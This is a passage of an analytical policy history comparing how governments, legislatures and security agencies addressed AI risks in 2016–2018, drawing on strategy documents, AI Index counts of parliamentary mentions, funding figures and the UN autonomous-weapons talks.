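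Near the end of its plan, the State Council called for an early-warning system for AI security, tests of products and systems, and supervision of the design of algorithms as well as their use. It also told officials to pay attention to complexity, uncertainty and interpretability, which shows that someone who helped draft the plan knew what made machine learning hard to regulate. China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, and the beginnings of a system of AI law and an ability to assess and control AI security by 2025. These targets were vaguer than the ones for industry, which came with figures in yuan, but few governments at the time gave any dates for rules on AI.

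The State Council also ranked the risks, telling officials to focus on employment in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term. Loss of control has no clear place in that ranking. The plan comes closest to mentioning it when it lists "robot alienation" among the shared international problems that China would help to study. Chinese writers use the same word for Marx's idea that things people have made can come to dominate them, so the phrase could well refer to machines escaping human control. But the plan uses the phrase only once and does not explain it. This is weak evidence that the State Council took the risk seriously, although it does suggest that one of the drafters had thought about it.

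Two features of the plan suggest caution about the word "safe". The heading of the section on laws and ethics describes them as measures to "promote the development of AI", so the State Council saw rules largely as a means to growth. It also expected AI to detect changes in the psychology of groups and to play an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". The State Council treated this as a benefit, though it is very close to the mass surveillance that Dafoe counted among the possible misuses of AI. The State Council also made military use a goal, with AI supporting command decisions and defence equipment, but did not discuss the danger of weapons that choose their own targets.

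### Canada and France

The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of March 2017 is often called the first national AI strategy. It began as a short passage in Canada's federal budget. Its first three aims were to train and attract researchers, to build up centres in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, and to support a national research community. The fourth was "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI. The government named no particular harm and did not mention safety or loss of control. Tim Dutton, who compiled an early overview of national AI strategies, described Canada's as mainly a plan for research and talent.

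A paragraph-by-paragraph comparison with the State Council's long plan would be unfair, because a budget passage has room for little besides the spending it announces. The Canadian passage's omission of safety is therefore only modest evidence of what ministers thought, and better evidence of what they were funding.

France produced a much fuller document, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, which the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani wrote for the prime minister. It appeared in March 2018, just before Macron launched his strategy. Villani treated existential threats as speculation and concentrated on algorithms that already affected people's lives. He called for experts who could audit algorithms, and he wanted developers to assess in advance whether a system might discriminate, much as European law already required them to assess risks to privacy. He also discussed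 autonomous weapons and suggested an observatory to monitor their spread. Unusually, he devoted a whole part of the report to the environment, including the energy computing would consume.

Villani ranked the risks much as the Lords did in their report less than three weeks later. Both took bias and opaque decisions seriously and treated superintelligence as outside practical politics. Villani's proposals did not bind the government, and Macron's speech is a better guide to which of them it adopted.

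### AI as a security threat

National strategies are meant to promote something, so they naturally emphasised opportunities. Security documents are a useful check because they are meant to identify threats.

In February 2016, a month before AlphaGo's match in Seoul, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, discussed AI in the cyber and technology section of his annual Worldwide Threat Assessment to Congress. He distinguished narrow AI from general AI, which he thought might still be decades away. He was concerned about cyberattacks that exploit AI systems, difficulty identifying attackers, better foreign weapons and spying, accidents, and unemployment. He noted that false data and unexpected behaviour by algorithms had already caused sharp movements on the stock market, and that an enemy might deliberately deceive an automated system. Obama used a similar example when he spoke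 to Wired that summer, so he may have been drawing on what his intelligence officials had told him.

Clapper seems to have ranked AI below gene editing as a threat. In the same assessment, he listed gene editing among the weapons of mass destruction, but grouped AI with household devices and data theft, as something that would make many existing threats worse.

Clapper's successor, Daniel Coats, presented the next assessment in May 2017. He repeated much of Clapper's list of risks, including accidents and unemployment, but described them as results of what adversaries might do with AI. This framing fits unemployment poorly. It probably reflects the document's purpose more than a new theory of the risk, but it turned a discussion of how AI systems fail into one about rival countries.

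Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2017 treated AI as important, but almost entirely as a matter of international rivalry. It listed AI among the emerging technologies in which the United States should lead, and described it as a tool competitors could use to analyse stolen or purchased personal data. It noted the field's rapid progress, "from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons", but drew no conclusion about accidents or control.

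The 2017 edition of the British government's National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies covered floods, pandemics, industrial accidents, terrorism and cyberattacks, but did not list AI as a risk. This is weak evidence of how seriously officials took AI, because the Cabinet Office was assessing only emergencies that might happen within five years. An official who accepted Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence could still have left it out. The five-year limit is open to criticism, since it left the government without a public list that could include slower or more distant dangers. The 2023 edition listed AI among the "chronic" risks that build up over time.

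British security officials have since become much more direct. The House of Lords Library quotes the director general of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, warning about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". None of the four security documents from 2016 and 2017 contains a similar warning.

### The documents side by side

The table leaves out money and new institutions. Its last column covers only loss of control and other long-term risks, because nearly all the documents contained proposals on jobs or skills.

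| Document | Main risks named | Loss of control or long-term risk | What the authors proposed about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | Jobs, bias, opaque decisions, privacy, weapons | Quoted Hawking; described work on safe interruption | A commission that might have covered it |
| European Parliament, February 2017 | Liability, jobs, privacy, safety of robots | AI may surpass human intellect; people must keep control | Research into long-term risks; kill switches |
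| Canada's strategy, March 2017 | None in particular | None | Nothing |
| China's plan, July 2017 | Jobs, privacy, security, social ethics | "Robot alienation"; "controllable" AI | International study; monitoring and assessment |
| Villani report, March 2018 | Bias, opaque decisions, jobs, weapons, energy use | Set aside as speculation | Nothing |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, April 2018 | Bias, jobs, liability, crime, weapons | Superintelligence ranked below "mundane" risks | Nothing |
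| US threat assessment, February 2016 | Deceived systems, foreign weapons, accidents, jobs | General AI perhaps decades away | Nothing; assessments do not make policy |
| US threat assessment, May 2017 | Much the same, through adversaries' use of AI | None | Nothing |
| US National Security Strategy, December 2017 | Rivals' use of AI | None | Nothing |
| UK risk register, 2017 | AI not listed | None | Nothing |

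In the documents in the table, officials and legislators were most specific about harms that existing institutions already handled. Courts deal with liability, data regulators with privacy, and labour ministries with jobs. The European Parliament and the State Council stand out because each proposed some work on longer-term dangers, but neither explained what those dangers were.

### How scholars compared the approaches

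*Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2018), by Corinne Cath, Sandra Wachter and other Oxford researchers, is the best-known academic comparison from the period. It covers the White House report of October 2016, the Commons report, and the European Parliament's work as it stood that autumn, before the vote. For each, the researchers asked what a good society with AI would look like, who was responsible for creating it, and where the recommendations fell short. They concluded that all three dealt adequately with a range of ethical, social and economic questions but lacked an overall political vision and a long-term strategy.

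That verdict is fair, but it was not a complaint that governments had neglected superintelligence. By a long-term strategy, Cath and colleagues meant a plan for the kind of society that AI should serve, and a government could satisfy them without considering loss of control. They proposed an international council on AI and data ethics and a commitment to human dignity as the guiding principle.

The three approaches differed in who was supposed to act. The White House relied heavily on companies, professional societies and existing regulators. The European Parliament wanted a new law, and wrote more about robots than about software. The MPs wanted a body of experts to work out what was needed. These choices mostly reflect how each system usually governs, so they are weak evidence that Europe was the most worried and America the least. The European Parliament was always likely to propose legislation,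 and the White House discussed superintelligence at greater length than either of the others.

In *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (2021), Huw Roberts and colleagues found that the differences had lasted. They compared the European and American strategies that followed, asking how desirable each side's aims were and how far it was achieving them. They thought both sides could improve, especially the United States.

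### Taking a paragraph on ethics for a policy

Most of these strategies and parliamentary reports contain a passage on ethics, and the main mistake in reading them is to treat that passage as a policy. Ethics appealed to governments because it sounded responsible, cost little and could even help with sales. *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, the UK Parliament's press notice for the Lords report, presents putting ethics at the centre of AI as the best way to secure "a major boost to the economy". The peers may have been sincere, but a government that adopts ethics for the sake of growth has a reason to drop any ethical commitment that slows growth.

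The proposals from the European Parliament, the Lords and Canada placed no enforceable duties on anyone. The European Parliament's code for engineers was voluntary. The Lords wrote only that their five principles "could become the basis" for a shared framework, and they thought regulation specific to AI was inappropriate at that stage. Canada's "thought leadership" came with no requirement for anyone to behave differently.

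Other recommendations in the same documents specified who should act and what they should do. The Lords wanted the bodies that fund AI research to require applicants to show how their work might be misused, and an applicant who ignored this could lose a grant. The European Parliament proposed that producers insure their robots. Both recommendations asked others to act, so they show that the legislators had thought about a remedy, but only later decisions could show whether a government accepted it.

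*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) identified 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. The guidelines tended to agree on headings such as transparency, fairness and responsibility, but they differed on what the words meant and how to put them into practice. An organisation's endorsement of such a principle therefore reveals very little about that organisation. The legal scholar Ben Wagner had gone further in 2018, arguing that ethics was becoming a way to escape regulation.

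Wagner's suspicion doesn't fit every case. Principles can prepare the way for law, and officials who have never discussed bias are unlikely to legislate well against it. Looking for ethical language can also make a reader miss real policy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is about personal data and seldom appears in lists of AI policies. Yet legislators had agreed it before any of the strategies here existed, and it restricted the use of machines to make important decisions without human involvement. Companies that broke it faced heavy fines. The Commons committee expected it to give people a right to an explanation of such decisions, but Wachter and two colleagues argued in 2017 that it contained no such right.

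## Counting how often legislatures mentioned AI

Close reading can show what a document's drafters thought about AI, but measuring how much attention governments and legislatures gave it requires counting mentions. Researchers choose a set of records, such as transcripts of debates, search them for a term, decide what counts as one mention, and tally the results by year. This method is crude, but it captures routine remarks as well as striking ones.

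Most of the available counts come from Stanford's yearly AI Index. They measure only mentions, the lowest of the four levels of seriousness, and nearly all of them cover AI in general rather than its risks.

### What counts as one mention

For the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, searched the websites of the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". For Britain and Canada, it counted remarks, so a member who repeated a term within one speech was counted once, but was counted again if they used it after somebody else had spoken. For the United States, it counted events in the Congressional Record, such as the reading of a bill, however many people used the term.

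The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) advised readers to compare each country with its own past and not with other countries, because the counting methods and the records searched differed. If one member raised AI, a second replied about it, and the first came back to it, the exchange would count as three mentions in the British count and one in the American count. The British search covered both Houses, committees and Westminster Hall, where MPs hold extra debates, while the Canadian search covered only the House of Commons.

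McKinsey did not search for the abbreviation "AI", so it missed speakers who used only that or who spoke only about algorithms, robots or driverless cars. Omitting the abbreviation probably matters more for later years, when it was more familiar, so the real rise may have been steeper than the published one. However, McKinsey searched for its two terms separately, so it counted a remark that contained both twice.

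### The rise from 2016 to 2020

The table shows combined mentions of the two terms. Where it gives a range, each year's total fell within that range.

| Legislature | 2011–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress (events) | 0–11 | 27 | 67 | 92 | 120 | 129 |
| British Parliament (remarks) | 0–7 | 51 | 138 | 183–192 | 183–192 | 283 |
| Canadian House of Commons (remarks) | 0–2 | 0–2 | 18–38 | 18–38 | 18–38 | 18–38 |

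AI hardly came up in any of the three legislatures before 2016. In 2017 mentions rose about two and a half times in Congress and slightly more than that in the British Parliament, and Canadian MPs began to discuss AI with some regularity. AI had become a recurring subject in Congress but was still a minor one, with 67 events that year, little more than one a week, in a legislature that deals with thousands of bills.

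Bloomberg Government, a service that tracks US government records, separately counted the bills, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports that used at least one of about a dozen AI-related keywords. (The Research Service is a non-partisan body that prepares briefings for lawmakers.) In 2019 the AI Index reported that the number of these documents had increased more than tenfold in the 2017–2018 Congress compared with earlier years.

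Whether "tenfold" is right depends on the comparison. According to the 2021 AI Index, the 2017–2018 Congress produced 149 such documents. That is about twelve times the average for the previous eight Congresses, which was about 12, but less than seven times the 22 produced by the busiest of them. Either way, the increase was sharp. The next Congress produced 486, but exactly half were Research Service reports, which are better evidence of interest in AI among the lawmakers' researchers than among the lawmakers themselves.

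Counts for an unfinished year, or for an election year, are poor evidence that politicians have lost interest in AI. The 2019 edition of the AI Index showed mentions in the British and Canadian parliaments peaking in 2018 and then falling. But it was written before 2019 was over, and both countries held general elections that autumn, so their parliaments sat less than usual. Two years later, the British totals for 2018 and 2019 were only nine mentions apart, and the total for 2020 was about 50% higher than either.

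### Where 2017 falls in the longer series

The widest count is in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The institute's team searched legislative proceedings in 73 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, and found 1,557 mentions of AI in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. The 2024 figure was more than nine times the 2016 figure.

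Since 1,889 ÷ 9 is just under 210, legislatures in all 75 places together mentioned AI fewer than 210 times in 2016, an average of fewer than three mentions each. Many probably had none, since 18 of the 75 had none even in 2024.

If mentions of AI had risen everywhere in 2017 as fast as they did in the British Parliament, by a factor of 2.7, the world total would still have been below 570, less than a third of the 2024 level. This is a rough ceiling, and the true figure was probably lower, because Britain was one of the countries where legislators talked about AI most. Mentions rose in 2017, but most of the growth came later.

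The exact totals are less reliable than the trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) reported 2,175 mentions in 80 countries for 2023, but a year later the institute put the 2023 figure at 1,557. The total fell because it had lost some countries from its sample and had started counting all mentions in one legislative session as one.

The new unit affected countries unevenly. Under the old one, Britain had the most mentions from 2016 to 2023, with 1,490, and Spain was second with 886. Under the new one, Spain was first with 1,200 mentions from 2016 to 2024, and Britain had 710. Spain's new total is exactly its old total plus the 314 mentions it recorded in 2024, so the change did not affect its earlier count, while it more than halved Britain's. Neither ranking means much when the unit makes this much difference.

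The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI instead of mentions. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Witnesses are better evidence of attention than mentions, because a committee has to choose them and set aside time to hear them. Five witnesses would fill only one or two hearings. In the Congress of 2017–2018, about three-fifths of the witnesses came from government or universities and 13 per cent from industry. Industry's share has since risen to 37 per cent, so lawmakers now hear much more from people who profit from AI.

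### Counting laws

Passing a law is harder than making a remark, so counting laws should give a better measure of commitment. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* found that 127 countries together passed one law containing the words "artificial intelligence" in 2016 and 37 in 2022. The 2025 edition, which covers a slightly different set of countries, reports 40 for 2024.

Some of these laws have very little to do with AI. One American example is a spending act for 2019 covering energy, water, military construction and veterans. It qualifies because it encourages agencies to consider training workers in fields that include AI. Stanford HAI dealt with this in the 2024 edition by grading each law's relevance to AI as low, medium or high.

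The team also classed each law of medium or high relevance as "expansive" if it aimed to build up a country's AI capabilities, "restrictive" if it limited how people may use AI, both, or neither. It found three of these laws for 2017, one each on national security, commerce and public finance, and classed all three as expansive. For 2023 it classed 13 as expansive and 8 as restrictive. Three laws are too few for a percentage, but they fit the emphasis on promoting AI in the national strategies of the time.

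Searching for the phrase also misses laws that regulate AI without naming it, such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

Counts of laws depend on the method as much as counts of mentions do. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI switched to another database and to the G20 group of large economies, and found no AI laws in 2016 and 11 in 2025. Russia had 20 laws in the 2025 edition but 5 in the 2026 edition, even though the newer count covers an extra year. China had one law for the whole decade, the same as Argentina. That figure leaves out the State Council's 2017 plan and understates China's attention to AI, because the cabinet and the ruling party make most of the policy there.

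### What a bare count leaves out

The most serious weakness of these counts as a measure of concern about risk is that they include every mention of AI, whatever the speaker thought. Stanford HAI found that in 2022 British legislators discussed the risks of automation, Japanese legislators considered how to protect human rights from AI, and Zambian legislators wondered whether AI could help to forecast the weather. All of these add to the same total, as would a minister's announcement of a new research centre or a member's joke about robots.

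Growth rates also make a subject that starts from almost nothing seem more prominent than it is. The AI Index reports, for example, that 0.01 per cent of American companies' earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, mentioned AI in 2010. By 2018 the share was 0.42 per cent. That is a 42-fold increase, but more than 99 calls in every 100 still did not mention AI.

The legislative counts give the number of mentions of AI, but not the share of all debates or remarks in which it came up, so a parliament that sat for longer would seem more interested. They also don't show how AI ranked against other problems. Counting mentions of "climate change" or "terrorism" in the same way would help with that and take very little extra work.

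### How a second search term helps

The AI Index did try to separate subjects in its 2019 analysis of the news. It used the GDELT Project, which monitors online news in 65 languages, to find articles containing "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning" over about two and a half years, starting in January 2017. It then checked how many also contained a word connected with a particular concern.

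| Concern | Second search terms | Share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | job, jobs, employment, unemployment | 17.7% |
| Bias | bias, biases, biased | 2.4% |
| Autonomous weapons | killer robot(s), autonomous weapon(s) | 0.99% |

Words about jobs appeared about seven times as often as words about bias and about eighteen times as often as words about weapons. If politicians learned about AI mainly from the news, that may explain why jobs were the risk they raised most readily.

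The figure for jobs probably overstates concern by more than the figure for weapons does. "Job" is a common word, and an article might contain it because a company was hiring engineers or because a program did a good job, while few articles would use "killer robot" for an unrelated reason. The search for bias would miss an article that used only "discrimination" or "unfair". The AI Index used no terms for loss of control, so its figures don't measure how much the press wrote about superintelligence.

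The same technique would work on legislatures. A count designed to isolate AI risk in, say, the British Parliament from 2015 to 2018 could go like this:

1. Collect every remark that contains "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "AI" or a related term such as "autonomous weapon", and count each remark once.
2. Search those remarks for separate lists of words about jobs, bias, misuse, weapons and loss of control. The last list might include "superintelligence", "extinction" and "human control".
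3. Have two people independently read the remarks that match, and discard any that don't concern a risk from AI.
4. Have them read a random sample of the remaining remarks too, to estimate how many risks the word lists missed.
5. Report each risk as a share of all remarks about AI, and remarks about AI as a share of all remarks.

In an invented example, the first step finds 200 remarks, 40 of which contain a word about jobs. The coders read those 40 and decide that 24 concern jobs lost to AI. They then read 40 of the other 160 and find 2 that raise the same worry in different words, which suggests about 8 among the full 160. The estimate is 24 + 8 = 32 remarks, or 16 per cent of the 200, whereas the word search alone would have given 20 per cent. The correction could be much larger for loss of control, since "human control" might refer to a drone, a border or a disease.

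The coders should also record the speaker's attitude. A member who calls superintelligence science fiction and one who asks ministers to fund research on the risk have both mentioned it, so a combined count would not show whether Parliament was worried. A careful reader could classify the British Parliament's 138 mentions from 2017 by hand in a few days.

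## Money, offices, laws and treaty talks

Even an accurate count of parliamentary remarks would show only what legislators talked about, and a member can raise a risk from AI in a few seconds and never return to it. Paying for research or staffing an office takes money and people away from something else, so governments are less likely to do it just for show.

### Why cost matters, and why purpose matters too

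Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader initially thinks a government is as likely to be worried about losing control of AI as not. Suppose also that 90 per cent of worried governments mention the risk in speeches, and that 70 per cent of unworried ones do too, because it sounds responsible. Hearing such a speech should raise the reader's estimate that the government is worried from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.6).

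Now suppose that 30 per cent of worried governments pay for research on controlling AI, but only 3 per cent of unworried ones do. Finding such a programme should raise the estimate to 91 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.33). Finding no programme should lower it only to about 42 per cent, because most worried governments wouldn't have one either.

The research programme is good evidence of concern because governments that aren't worried about AI seldom pay for one. Its price matters only because it deters them. A military AI project could cost a hundred times as much without being evidence of concern, since a government with no worries might also want it. It therefore helps to sort costly steps by whether they were meant to advance AI, use it in government or war, or reduce its risks, and to ask whether the government would still have wanted each step if AI carried no risk.

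Some spending served both the adoption of AI and its safety. In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding work on machine-learning systems that can explain their decisions. The work helped the military adopt AI, because soldiers are more likely to use a system they understand, but it also addressed a weakness that worried safety researchers. It is fair to count the money under both purposes, but adding the two totals together would count it twice.

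### Congress: a hearing, a caucus and some bills

On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". His office described it in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* as the first hearing in Congress solely about AI. Cruz's opening statement was mostly about growth and American leadership. He mentioned privacy briefly, and on jobs he spoke only of new opportunities. His clearest warning was that "ceding leadership" to China, Russia and others could harm national security.

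Other senators raised risks. Inverse reported that Bill Nelson of Florida cited Musk's prediction that robots would take many jobs and asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the five witnesses, told the senators that OpenAI's mission was to build safe, advanced AI and distribute its benefits to everyone. According to the Computing Research Association's report *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), the witnesses asked for research money and for work on security, safety and ethics, while the senators seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation. A subcommittee hearing takes little effort from Congress, and this one did not commit it to any action.

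The House AI Caucus cost even less. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, launched it in May 2017. A caucus is a club of members with a shared interest. It cannot pass bills or spend public money, and Congress has hundreds of them. This one is useful as evidence mainly because it shows which few members cared enough to organise, and Delaney soon went further.

On 12 December 2017 Delaney introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, one of the first bills in Congress devoted entirely to AI. It would have required the Department of Commerce to set up an advisory committee on AI. The bill defined general AI separately from narrow AI, but the committee would have focused mainly on competitiveness, the workforce, education, data sharing and international cooperation.

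The House sent the bill to six committees. ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* shows eight co-sponsors and no major action after 22 May 2018, when the bill reached a research subcommittee. The Senate version got no further than the Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) gives its status as "Introduced - Dead". Most bills in Congress end this way, so its failure is weak evidence of hostility. A law passed at the start of 2021 created an advisory committee similar to the one the bill had proposed.

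Center for Data Innovation's *AI Legislation in 2018* lists this bill and four others. Only one of them became law that year.

| Bill | What it would do | Main purpose | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act | Set up an advisory committee at the Department of Commerce | Advancing AI, with some attention to its effects | Died in committee |
| AI in Government Act | Set up a laboratory to help agencies adopt AI | Using AI | Failed in 2018; a later version became law in December 2020 |
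| AI Reporting Act | Require a plan for AI research and federal use of AI | Advancing and using AI | Did not become law |
| National Security Commission on AI Act | Set up an independent commission | Advancing AI for national security | Became law in August 2018 through the annual defence act |
| SMART BASE Act | Study automation and AI on military bases | Using AI | Did not become law |

None of the five had reducing risk as its main purpose. The bill that came closest, the SELF DRIVE Act on self-driving cars, is not in the table. The House passed it in September 2017, but it stalled in the Senate. It would have made manufacturers submit safety assessments while letting each of them put up to 100,000 vehicles a year on the road without meeting some existing safety standards. The members who voted for it wanted the technology to arrive soon and be reasonably safe, and the bill is better evidence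 of how the House weighed those two aims than anything in the table.

The commission that Congress did create, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had 15 members and could spend up to $10 million. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired it. In some ways it resembled the expert panel that Clinton had said she would appoint, but Congress gave it the narrower task of reviewing American competitiveness, investment, recruitment, the risks of foreign advances in AI, ethics, and the protection of data. The members interpreted their task more broadly, and in their final report in March 2021 they warned that more general AI might bring new dangers and require work to keep systems aligned with human goals. They also recommended raising civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

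### A science office without scientists

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council recommended that officials watch for signs of general AI and report them to the White House. Most of that work would have fallen to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which runs the Council. The office shrank from about 135 staff under Obama to about 35 by the middle of 2017, and by then the last people in its science division had left.

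The long gap before a new director took office is more significant than the departures, since Obama's appointees would have left anyway when the presidency changed hands. Obama's science adviser took office two months into his first term. Trump did not nominate a director until the summer of 2018, and the nominee, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, started work in January 2019.

This office still existed in law, so a list of government bodies responsible for AI in 2017 would have included it and made the White House seem better prepared than it was. The cuts affected all of science policy, though, so they don't show that Trump's staff had considered the risks of AI and rejected them. In May 2018 the White House met with companies to discuss AI and set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of senior officials from several agencies. The committee focused mainly on research,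 skills and removing barriers to innovation.

### The Pentagon spends on using AI

The Defense Department was moving faster. In April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's staff had people label objects such as vehicles in the footage, trained image-recognition models on the labels, and sent the first models to units in the Middle East by the end of the year. The project had about $70 million for its first year. Work later became vice-chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

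Maven was a serious commitment, with money, staff, a deadline and a working product, but its purpose was to use AI in war. The best-known objection came from outside government, in an April 2018 letter signed by several thousand Google employees against their company's part in the project. In June, Google decided not to renew its contract.

The same month, the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread such projects across the armed forces. For the 2020 budget year, it asked Congress for about $927 million for AI and machine learning, including $208 million for the centre, though Congress often changes such requests. The department's AI strategy, which it summarised for the public in February 2019, made "military ethics and AI safety" one of its five areas of work, and the centre hired staff to work on ethics. The department evidently cared whether its systems would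 work as intended, as any military buyer does, but it did not publish how much of the money went to safety.

An older rule is better evidence of concern about weapons. Since 2012 the department had required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development. Although "appropriate" is vague, the rule slowed the department's own programmes, and a government that saw no danger would have had little reason to adopt it.

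### What other governments announced

The AI Index collected the sums attached to national strategies, converting them to dollars at the rates of December 2020.

| Country | Announced funding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (2017) | CAD 125 million ($97 million) | Five years |
| Singapore (2017) | SGD 150 million ($113 million) | Five years |
| Britain (2018) | £950 million ($1.3 billion) | Not given |
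| France (2018) | €1.5 billion ($1.8 billion) | To 2022 |
| Germany (2018) | €3 billion ($3.6 billion) | To 2025 |
| India (2018) | 70 billion rupees ($949 million) | Not given |
| South Korea (2019) | 2.2 trillion won ($2 billion) | Not given |
| China (2017), United States (2019) | No figure | |

The totals need adjusting for population and duration before they are compared. Canada and Singapore announced similar amounts, but Singapore's programme came to about $4 a person each year and Canada's to about 50 cents. Germany's €3 billion covered a longer period than France's €1.5 billion. The AI Index counted a document as a strategy only if its aims included supporting the development of AI, so money for a data-protection regulator or a weapons treaty would not appear in the table.

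The sum a government announces can also be much larger than what a ministry later gets to spend. India's strategy came with a figure of 70 billion rupees, but in 2019 the electronics ministry proposed its own national AI programme with 4 billion, less than 6 per cent as much. The two plans came from different bodies, so the second was not simply a cut in the first, but the larger figure alone was still a very poor guide to what India was about to spend.

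Such mistakes are most common with figures for China. In its 2017 plan, the State Council set targets for the size of the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (roughly $150 billion) by 2030. Most of that industry is in private companies, but many people have quoted the targets as government spending. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, researchers at Georgetown University, estimated in 2019 that the Chinese government had spent between about $2 billion and $8 billion on AI research in 2018. The range is wide because China publishes little about its military research. Even the high end is far below the industry targets.

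In October 2017 the United Arab Emirates appointed Omar Al Olama, who was 27, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Journalists widely described him as the first in the world. The appointment was a weaker signal of commitment than a cabinet seat would usually be, because seats were less scarce than usual: the same reshuffle also produced ministers for food security and for advanced sciences. The post was also mainly for promoting AI. In July 2018 the ministry signed an agreement with India's investment agency, and the two sides planned a committee to increase investment in AI start-ups and research.

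Britain set up two bodies. The Office for AI, a joint unit of the business and digital ministries, was to carry out the government's deal with the AI industry. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which May had promoted at Davos, was to advise on how to govern data and AI. A government that saw no risks would have had little reason to create the centre, which is true of few other new institutions anywhere in this period. The centre later published a substantial review of bias in algorithms. But it could only advise, and ministers never gave it the legal independence they had said they intended. In 2024 they renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which sounds more like a body for promoting AI.

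### How much of Britain's £950 million went to safety?

Britain's AI Sector Deal of April 2018 itemised its funding unusually clearly, so the share that went to reducing risk can be estimated.

The government described the headline figure of £950 million as up to £603 million of newly allocated funding and up to £342 million from existing budgets. More than a third of the total was therefore money that ministries already had. The £603 million also included contributions from companies and universities, so not all of it was public money.

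The next step is to look for anything whose purpose was to reduce risk. The clearest item is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with £9 million:

- as a share of the headline figure, 9 ÷ 950 = 0.9 per cent
- as a share of the newly allocated money, 9 ÷ 603 = 1.5 per cent

Even the larger figure overstates spending on safety research, because the centre was set up to advise on policy and ethics and did no technical work on keeping AI systems reliable or under human control. The deal had no separate sum for that work, so none of the money can be traced to safety research.

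The true share was probably a little higher. University researchers could use general AI grants to study safety, and a separate £250 million for self-driving vehicles must have paid for some safety testing. Somebody would have to read the individual grants to find out how much. But ministers did not choose to fund safety research through those grants, and did not even know about most of the applications, so the grants are weak evidence of how seriously ministers took the risk.

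In 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute used about $7 million of it to fund 37 projects. Researchers were therefore ready to do such work, and a government could have matched that first round with less than 1 per cent of Britain's headline figure.

The same calculation is impossible for the United States in 2017. The Council's 2016 research plan had a strategy on safety, but no budget for it. According to the AI Index, the government first published a total for its AI research spending in September 2019, when civilian agencies planned to spend $973.5 million in the 2020 budget year, although the Council had estimated in 2016 that the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one included unclassified military research and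 the later one left out the Defense Department. Neither includes a separate amount for safety.

American agencies re-announced money too. In September 2018 DARPA launched a campaign called AI Next, worth more than $2 billion over several years. DARPA said the money covered "new and existing programs", but news reports often treated it as new investment.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons were the only AI risk on which governments held formal international talks in 2017. The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had discussed the subject informally for three years before setting up a Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016. According to the United Nations, the group was to meet for ten days in 2017.

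The UN expert group on autonomous weapons met for five days in 2017, after its first session was cancelled over unpaid dues. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, an account for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, explains that Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. Brazil paid later in the year, and the group met in Geneva from 13 to 17 November. At that meeting, Brazil called for a ban on these weapons for the first time.

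Eighty-six countries took part. By the end of the week, 22 had endorsed a ban, with Iraq and Uganda joining the list. Israel, Russia, Turkey, Britain and the United States opposed one. As a compromise, France and Germany proposed that states sign a political declaration and a code of conduct, neither legally binding.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argued that nobody should delegate the decision to kill to a machine, and several countries feared an arms race. Among the opponents, the United States and Britain thought it "too early" to support a prohibition, and Israel pointed to the weapons' "futuristic nature". Some officers and panellists argued that autonomous weapons could be more precise and so kill fewer civilians, but Egypt and Sierra Leone questioned this. Several governments preferred national weapons reviews, in which each country checks that its own new weapons are lawful.

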